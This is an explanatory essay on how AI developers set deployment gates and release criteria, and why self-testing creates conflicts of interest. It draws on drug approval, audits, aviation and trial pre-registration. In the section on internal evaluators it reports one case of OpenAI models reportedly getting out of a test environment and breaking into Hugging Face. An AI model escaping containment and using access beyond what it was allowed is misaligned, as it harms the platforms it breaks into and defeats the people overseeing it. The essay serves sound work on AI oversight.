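# Setting release criteria in advance when AI developers test their own models

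## What is a deployment gate, and why set it before testing?

AI developers test their most capable models for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. The company that built the model usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. Since 2023 a growing number of these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

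A framework controls releases through a deployment gate, a rule that the developer may release a model only if it meets stated conditions. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, compared its first framework to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell anything. The comparison is limited because an aircraft maker knows what the aircraft is for, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. An AI gate therefore has to cover abilities that nobody has yet seen in any model.

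### The seven components

Suppose a developer worries that its next chatbot could help amateurs make biological weapons. A complete gate would have seven components, and the developer might fill them in like this:

| Component | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What do testers count? | Correct answers to 200 questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures |
| Line | Which result triggers a response? | 60% correct |
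| Evidence needed | How sure must the developer be? | The whole margin of error lies below 60% |
| Person who decides | Who opens or shuts the gate? | The chief safety officer |
| Consequence | What follows at or above the line? | No customer gets access until stronger safeguards are in place |
| Deadline | When must testing happen? | Two weeks before launch, then every six months |
| Rule for amendments | Who may change all this, and how? | The board, with public reasons, and never for a model already in testing |

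The evidence a rule requires can reverse the decision, even when the score stays the same. Suppose the model answers 110 of the 200 questions correctly, or 55%, which is under the line. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so the model's true rate could be over the line. The example rule requires the developer to show with enough confidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This result doesn't show that, so the developer can't deploy the model. If the rule instead blocked deployment only when testing proved the model had the ability, the same 55% would let the developer deploy it. Several companies faced this kind of doubt in 2025, when they released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*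 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Evidence also includes elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A model that refuses every question scores zero, even if it could answer them correctly. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

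The people who weigh the test results need not make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Testing deadlines matter because results go out of date as developers keep improving models and users keep finding better ways to prompt them. But deadlines can also rush the testing. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed elicitation.

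Developers have been most willing to write rules for amending their policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve provide for updates, but only nine describe a level of ability that would call for new protections, and only nine give conditions for stopping a deployment.

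### Two kinds of threshold and a standard

Frameworks use "threshold" for two different things, and confusing them makes a gate look firmer than it is.

A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires a response. One example is that the model can give a person with basic technical training the help they need to make a known biological weapon. Nobody can directly test whether this would happen in the real world. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal experiment, which would give amateurs a model and basic equipment, instruct them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model.

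Developers run easier and safer tests instead, and for those they need an indicative threshold, which is a test score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The 60% in the table is an example. A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a high score is that it has it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about laboratory work is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that answers them well may still be no use to an amateur at a bench. A developer may therefore respond to a high score with more testing before it concludes anything. This is also a reason to set the indicative threshold low, so that a model reaches it while still some way from being dangerous.

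A safeguard standard describes the protections a model must have before release once it reaches a capability threshold. For example, a standard might require that skilled attackers, given two weeks, fail to get usable weapons instructions out of the finished product. A developer can usually still release a model that reaches the threshold if its protections meet the standard. The debate then shifts from what the model can do to whether the protections work.

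### What counts as deployment

Deployment can mean selling public access to a model, opening it to a few vetted partners, or letting the developer's own staff use it. It can also mean publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone can then copy and alter. Gates differ in which of these they cover.

OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), defined deployment as release "for external impact". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) used the term more broadly to include internal use, saying that a developer that could not stop users from getting help with bioweapons should not deploy the model even internally. Later frameworks often treat internal use differently depending on the type of risk. According to METR, Google DeepMind reviews its safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and it also requires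 a review before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers decisions to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

The split makes sense because a model that could help a terrorist is most dangerous once the public can use it, so public release is roughly the right point for a gate, apart from the risk that someone steals the weights. A model that can hack on its own, or do the work of AI researchers, may be dangerous as soon as staff start running it, and a gate at public release would then come too late. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its original framework was obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking, and that it had put requirements in place for development itself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

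### If-then commitments

A gate written before anyone knows the test results is one form of if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated test result or ability appears. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Such commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the risk can all support them. Those who expect dangerous models soon also expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while those who think the danger is remote expect that developers will have to do little more than some testing.

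The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which in 2023 was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. ARC Evals published its own general account a week later. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a framework that allowed release only of models whose risk was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish frameworks, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve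 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count the frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Why the timing matters

A developer could also run its tests first and then decide, in good faith, what the results mean. The trouble with that is arithmetic.

Suppose a model is unsafe, but the test is noisy, so that the model has a 20% chance of passing anyway. (Passing here means scoring below the line.) If the developer has committed to that one test, the chance of wrongly opening the gate is 20%. Now suppose the developer can choose afterwards among five versions of the test. One version might use a different set of questions, another might allow the model fewer attempts, and another might mark half-right answers more strictly. Each is defensible. If the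 five results are independent, the chance that the unsafe model fails all of them is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, and the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. A test that would have stopped four unsafe models in five now stops one in three.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A team that sees an alarming result has good reason to look for flaws in the test, and it will often find real ones, fix them and run the test again. It rarely examines a reassuring result as closely, so it tends to stop looking for flaws once the model passes. Real versions of a test would overlap and their results would tend to agree, so the true figure would be somewhere between 20% and 67%.

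The freedom to choose also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that half the models tested are unsafe, and that a safe model passes any one version of the test 90% of the time. If the developer fixes a single version in advance, about 18% of the models that pass are unsafe. If the developer can choose freely among five versions, about 40% are.

Running five versions of a test does no harm in itself. If the developer had required beforehand that a model pass all five, an unsafe model would get through about three times in 10,000. But that rule would also hold back about 41% of safe models. METR worried from the start that tests would miss early signs of danger, and also that they would constantly raise false alarms. Someone has to choose how much of one error to accept to avoid the other, and it is easier to choose honestly before the model is finished and a launch date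 is set.

Setting release criteria in advance also helps developers prepare safeguards, which take time to build. A developer that knows which test result will require them can start hiring and engineering before getting that result.

### What an advance rule leaves open

Fixing the test beforehand removes the choice among versions only to the extent that the text is exact. A developer that promises not to release a model that gives "meaningful help to novices" has named a capability threshold but left the measure, the line and the evidence open, so all five versions are still available to it. Even exact numbers may leave room for judgment. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before testing, but its decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such judgment can be reasonable, since a model may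 have memorised the answers or testers may find a fault in the questions. But it also restores some of the freedom that the number was meant to remove, and outsiders can see how much only if the developer published the number beforehand.

Setting the gate in advance also doesn't remove the noise from the test. In the example, the unsafe model still passes the single fixed test one time in five. If the questions have little to do with making weapons, fixing them early commits the developer to an irrelevant test. Developers may also be tempted to avoid a result that has costly consequences. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

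The developer can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Finally, a developer can set too loose a limit from the start. If it expects its next model to score 55%, it can publish a limit of 60% in its framework months ahead, run exactly the test it described, and keep its promise.

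## What goes wrong when developers grade their own products?

Because a developer both sets the limit and takes the test, it can publish a limit just above the score it expects. It also earns money if the model passes, while other people would bear most of the damage from a dangerous model.

Suppose, for illustration, that launching a model on schedule would bring its developer $400 million, and that the model has a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so unless users benefit enormously, the world would be better off if the developer waited. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it still expects to gain $300 million by launching.

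### When it pays to keep a promise

A published gate changes this calculation only if breaking it costs the developer something. A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise to delay a launch if

chance that outsiders find out × cost to the developer if they do > gain from launching on time

Suppose the model in the example has reached a capability threshold and its safeguards aren't ready. Launching anyway would be worth $300 million to the developer. If outsiders have a 40% chance of finding out, and the lost customers, fines and resignations would then cost $1 billion, the expected penalty is $400 million. That is more than the developer would gain by launching, so it keeps its promise.

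Now a rival launches a comparable model. Customers who would have waited may sign up with the rival and never come back, so launching on time is worth $600 million instead of $300 million. The expected penalty is still $400 million, and the developer breaks its promise, although its model is exactly as dangerous as before. To prevent this, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60%, or the cost would have to exceed $1.5 billion. The rival's launch may also lower the cost, because customers and critics tend to go easier on a company that only did what its competitor had already done. If the cost fell to $700 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 86%. (A rival can also have the opposite effect. If it has already taken most of the customers, there is less to gain by hurrying.)

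When developers test their own models, outsiders may struggle to detect a broken promise. They can see a launch, but they may never see the test results that should have stopped it. Vague promises make this worse because a developer can deny having broken them. Conscience can still lead developers to keep their promises. Some founders would hate to break a public promise and some staff would resign over it, which is one reason companies facing the same incentives may behave differently.

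### Testing to win approval

Economists have studied companies that gather the evidence for their own approval, mostly with drug makers in mind. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analyse a developer that pays for research and an evaluator that approves or rejects the product. The developer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both start with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good and revise it as results come in, because every result is public.

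Suppose the evaluator loses three times as much from a bad product as it gains from a good one. It will approve a product once the chance that it is good reaches 75%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. If the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it does research until the chance reaches 75% and then stops, because more results could only lower the chance of approval. A quarter of the products that the evaluator approves are bad. Its gains and losses cancel out, so the testing leaves it no better off than if it had rejected everything.

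An evaluator that can hold out for more evidence will demand more than 75%. This makes approval harder to win, so the developer gives up sooner when early results are poor and abandons some good products. Both sides do better if the evaluator commits to a standard before research starts. The best standard to commit to is more lenient than the one the evaluator would insist on case by case, because it keeps the developer researching.

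That result supports setting criteria in advance, though it concerns criteria that the evaluator sets. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is costly enough, or delay harmful enough, society can do better by letting the developer make its one request than by letting the evaluator set the standard. A strict evaluator ignores the developer's costs and profits, so it keeps too many good products off the market. If research were free and delay harmless, letting the evaluator set the standard would be better, because an evaluator committed to a standard would make no errors, while giving the developer authority would let through too many harmful products.

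AI fits these assumptions badly. The public learns about a model's tests mainly from its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model, and may not know how many other tests the developer ran. The people at risk from a biological weapon also can't protect themselves by not buying the chatbot. Most importantly, a developer following its own voluntary framework is both the researcher and the evaluator. Such a developer would skip the research and launch immediately if it had the payoffs that Henry and Ottaviani assume. Real developers do run tests, so they must expect to lose something by releasing a dangerous model, but they may not expect to lose enough to test adequately.

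Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, starts from a different assumption, that the developer already knows whether its product is any good and the regulator doesn't. The regulator announces a test, and the developer then decides whether to pay for a trial. A developer with a bad product will take the gamble only if its chance of passing, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore deter bad products by keeping their chance of passing below

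cost of the trial ÷ gain from approval

If a trial costs $15 million and approval is worth $100 million, the limit is 15%. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculates roughly the same limit for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before a drug maker seeks approval.

AI tests probably cost much less relative to the value of a launch. If the tests cost $2 million and the launch brings in $400 million, the limit on an unsafe model's chance of passing falls to 0.5%. A test that an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, like the noisy one in the earlier example, would give the developer an expected $80 million for $2 million of testing. Deterrence also works by stopping bad products before anyone tests them, but an AI developer has usually built its model already and may need the tests to find out whether it is dangerous. Tetenov also assumes that the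 regulator receives credible data, but the data may not be credible when the developer produces it.

Developers are also tempted to run many tests when each one is cheap. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude that a regulator should set a stricter standard for an applicant that tests many hypotheses at once, to the extent that the extra hypotheses don't add to the cost of the research. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the standard need not be stricter. Once a developer has automated its testing, running another version of a test may cost very little, so the stricter standard is probably appropriate for AI.

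### Auditors who depend on the polluter

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how honest results are when testers depend on the company they assess. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. This was so far below the cost of the work that some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

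The researchers studied 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for readings close to the repeat readings.

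Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, they reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the new rules changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the researchers hadn't simply recruited more honest auditors. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

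The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay would achieve little without repeat measurements, since a plant could still pay the auditor privately for a good report. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

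The comparison with AI is limited because AI capabilities are harder to measure reliably than chimney emissions. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney about ten days later and learn roughly what the first team should have found. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree in good faith about whether it has reached a capability threshold. Gujarat's regulator also acted on high pollution readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits, so plants had reason to clean up once they expected accurate reports. More honest AI testing would change developers' behaviour only if someone could impose a comparable penalty.

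### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Aircraft makers need a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new model, but the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees check compliance on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty readings activated MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

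The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "inherent conflicts of interest" in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. In 2013 a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 an employee with the same authority raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and the effect of faulty sensor data. The employee did not report these concerns to the FAA, Boeing did not change the design adequately, and both problems later contributed to the crashes.

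In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, and no rule required the company to share it. Much like the developer in the invented example after its rival's launch, Boeing was at the time under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and keep the MAX on schedule.

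Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), gave a more restrained account that supports the House report's main point. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the certification system did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were "adequately independent".

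Those employees at least represented a regulator that could refuse a certificate and ground the fleet, as the FAA did three days after the second crash. An AI developer's testers work under a voluntary framework and represent no such authority. Failures are also easier to trace in aviation. Investigators could connect two crashes to one piece of software within months, whereas nobody may ever learn that a chatbot helped someone plan an attack. But the watchdog described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent, and the agency built much of that record while relying on manufacturers' employees, so the case doesn't show that delegated testing usually ends in disaster.

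### The cost of declaring a threshold reached

A release criterion can add to an AI developer's conflict of interest. The greater the burden a capability threshold places on the developer, the more the developer gains by concluding that its model is still below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for its 2026 policy rewrite.

The promise-keeping condition shows why the size of the consequence matters. A developer facing an expected penalty of $400 million for misreporting a result has no reason to do so to avoid $50 million worth of safeguards, but it has a strong reason to do so to avoid a pause that would cost $2 billion. Misreporting need not involve a lie. When the evidence is ambiguous, sincere people can talk themselves into believing that the model hasn't reached the threshold, and outsiders will struggle to prove them wrong.

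The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite has described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but added that the company had probably not made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This testimony is useful because companies rarely admit that their own rules distort their judgment, but it is also convenient because it supports removing a burdensome commitment. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out dangerous abilities partly fit the argument, since they could still launch with those safeguards. We can't tell from that record what the same companies would have done if they had needed to pause for a long time instead.

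One way to get more honest declarations is to make their consequences milder. Another is to have someone other than the developer make them, and Anthropic changed less in this respect. Williams and Freund say the company is still "grading its own homework" because it sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports, which get independent review only in narrow circumstances.

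Milder consequences may also just give developers a reason to skew a different judgment. Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar precautions. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on this clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its model added little to the existing risk, even when the model added a lot.

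### Whom internal evaluators answer to

A company can try to protect its testers from these pressures by separating them from the people who want to launch the model. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly made the change in late July, shortly after its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

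"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own story.

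The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest, since neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate areas of risk. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, but the later statement names one executive to whom all of these leaders report. Whether this arrangement still counts as a preparedness team depends partly on how the term is defined.

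The evaluators' independence depends more on who decides their pay and promotion, whether they can take a warning to the board, and what happens if they object to a launch. The dispute settles none of these questions. A specialist inside a product or research team may understand the model better and hear about problems earlier, but may also find it harder to hold up colleagues' work. A separate team can be easier to ignore. Even a fully independent team could only advise, since OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

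Anthropic's policy has some protections for internal dissent. Williams and Freund list an anonymous channel for staff to report possible violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with much of its staff, so more people can notice when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, though this helps only if they are willing to speak up.

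### Why developers should still run tests

Developers have advantages as testers. They can examine unfinished versions of a model and versions that almost never refuse a request, and they can search the training data for leaked test answers. The people who trained a model also often know best how to get good performance out of it. An outsider with less access or skill may get a low score from a dangerous model and give false reassurance. The FAA's late understanding of MCAS shows how badly an outside evaluator can do when the manufacturer holds most of the knowledge.

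Bringing in outsiders for every version of a model would also take time, and developers may keep changing it until shortly before launch. Good outside reviewers may be scarce too. Anthropic argues that broader external review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by promising to work with them, which would show potential reviewers that demand exists.

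Secrecy can also make it hard for outsiders to check a developer's conclusions. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and so may the model's answers. Publishing both would let outsiders check the conclusions, but it could also help people trying to make such a weapon.

These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but much weaker reasons for letting the same company choose the limit, interpret the results and decide whether anyone checks them. Under the new rules in Gujarat, private auditors still took the measurements, but they no longer depended on the plant for their pay, and someone else repeated a fifth of their work. An AI developer could similarly run most of its own tests while outsiders repeated a random sample. The outsiders would need access to the model and to some dangerous material, so the need for secrecy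 would limit how many people could do this work.

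## What has committing in advance achieved in other fields?

Outsiders who repeat a developer's tests can catch false results, but they can't stop the developer from deciding afterwards which results matter. Medical researchers have long been able to do the same. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes, and researchers who choose what to emphasise after seeing the data will often find something that looks like a success. Since about 2000, governments and journals have tried to limit this choice through pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they see the data. The most important entry is the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment, which serves the same purpose as the measure in a deployment gate.

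### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

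Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, researchers could have picked their best result and claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the rate before 2000. We would expect this if registration had removed the choice of which result to report, a choice like the one among five versions of an AI test.

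But other things may have changed at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against several alternative explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments weren't held to tougher comparisons. Journals' preference for positive results can't explain the drop, because it would have made null results scarcer. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin warn against calling the link causal.

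Many of the later trials were probably under way before anyone registered them, which raises a further doubt. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if researchers had entered it in the public registry before publishing, and 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened. Registering late can still prevent outcome switching (reporting different measures from those registered before a study), but only if the researchers haven't yet seen the results.

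The 8% is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 trials. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 26%. In a later review of 120 very large trials, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Very large trials therefore often show no significant benefit, but perhaps not as often as the later heart trials did.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

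Registration leaves researchers with a reason to want a positive result, since journals may still prefer one. A publishing format called the registered report tries to remove that reason. It works like this:

1. Researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers revise it while changes are still cheap.
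3. The journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers run the study. They may add other analyses, but they must label them as unplanned.
5. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. They can object to departures from it, but not to a disappointing answer.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

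Researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Journals agree to publish registered reports even if the results are negative, which is more useful to someone repeating a famous experiment they doubt than to someone confident of a positive result. Registered reports may therefore include more false hypotheses, which could account for part of the gap. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the format also leaves fewer negative results unpublished and reduces false positives from flexible analysis, but their comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

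Some simple arithmetic shows why the 96% is suspicious even without a comparison group. Suppose half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and that a study finds support for a true hypothesis 80% of the time and for a false one 5% of the time. The share of positive results would be

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

or about 43%. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses and detect nearly every real effect. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, notes that studies in the field are notorious for having a low chance of detecting real effects. So even if registered reports attract unusually doubtful hypotheses, the ordinary literature is almost certainly missing many negative results.

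Registered reports encourage honest reporting by making publication independent of the result. A deployment gate can't do this, because its purpose is to make the launch depend on the result. An AI developer could still adopt part of this method by having outside reviewers approve its test plan before testing starts. The reviewers could then point out an irrelevant test or a limit that was too lenient while there was time to change it. This would not reduce how much the developer could lose from a bad result.

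### What happens when nobody enforces the plan

In the autumn of 2015, a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine checked whether leading medical journals held researchers to their registered plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires researchers to report the outcomes they planned and disclose any changes.

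For each trial, the team looked for a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began and compared its outcomes with those in the published paper. If the trial's researchers had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction. That figure may overstate the problem, because a single undisclosed secondary outcome was enough to count. In 13 trials (19%), researchers made the more serious error of leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether.

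Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions. They cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, eight of which examined whether switching favoured statistically significant results. In those eight, it did so in half of the trials. Switching can also have innocent causes, but readers can't tell which changes are innocent if researchers don't disclose them.

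The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%). The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors disagreed with the standard their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

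COMPare had no comparison group, so it can't show whether registration reduced switching, but the team could not have found the discrepancies without registered plans. In terms of the promise-keeping condition, switching was detectable but had few consequences for researchers, because the journals had already published their papers and often refused to correct them.

### NASA's launch constraint

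A space launch resembles an AI release more closely than a journal article does, because the review ends in a decision to go ahead or stop, and stopping is expensive. In 1986, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, described how NASA made this decision for the space shuttle.

Before each shuttle flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review at four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed this work and made their own case to the shuttle programme manager. About two weeks before launch, a senior official from headquarters chaired the final review. A separate document, the launch commit criteria, set conditions for launch day, including a minimum temperature of 31°F.

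NASA also had a rule that resembled an if-then commitment. An open problem with a critical part was a "launch constraint" until engineers had resolved it or given sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the flight. Managers faced a test of this rule in 1985, when a problem with the shuttle's booster rockets became too serious to ignore.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each shuttle booster. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings, but inspectors found 0.053 inches of erosion on one after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. As more damage appeared, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, increased the amount of erosion they considered acceptable. By March 1984 they had calculated that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA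 approved the next flight on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin. On a flight in April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, leaving only the backup ring, which eroded too but held.

In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. He could also waive it, and he did so for every flight that followed, including the six before Challenger's last. The officials in charge of the final two levels of review didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the programme manager.

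People involved also disagreed about what the rule meant. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required managers to address the problem at the next review. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought it prevented a launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem, although nobody had fixed the joint. Asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger launched.

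The evening before Challenger's launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Managers at Marshall objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion of about half an hour. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was dangerous, and they didn't have the data. An AI developer can reverse the burden of proof in the same way if its framework requires tests to rule out that a model is dangerous, but it instead asks whether the tests prove that it is.

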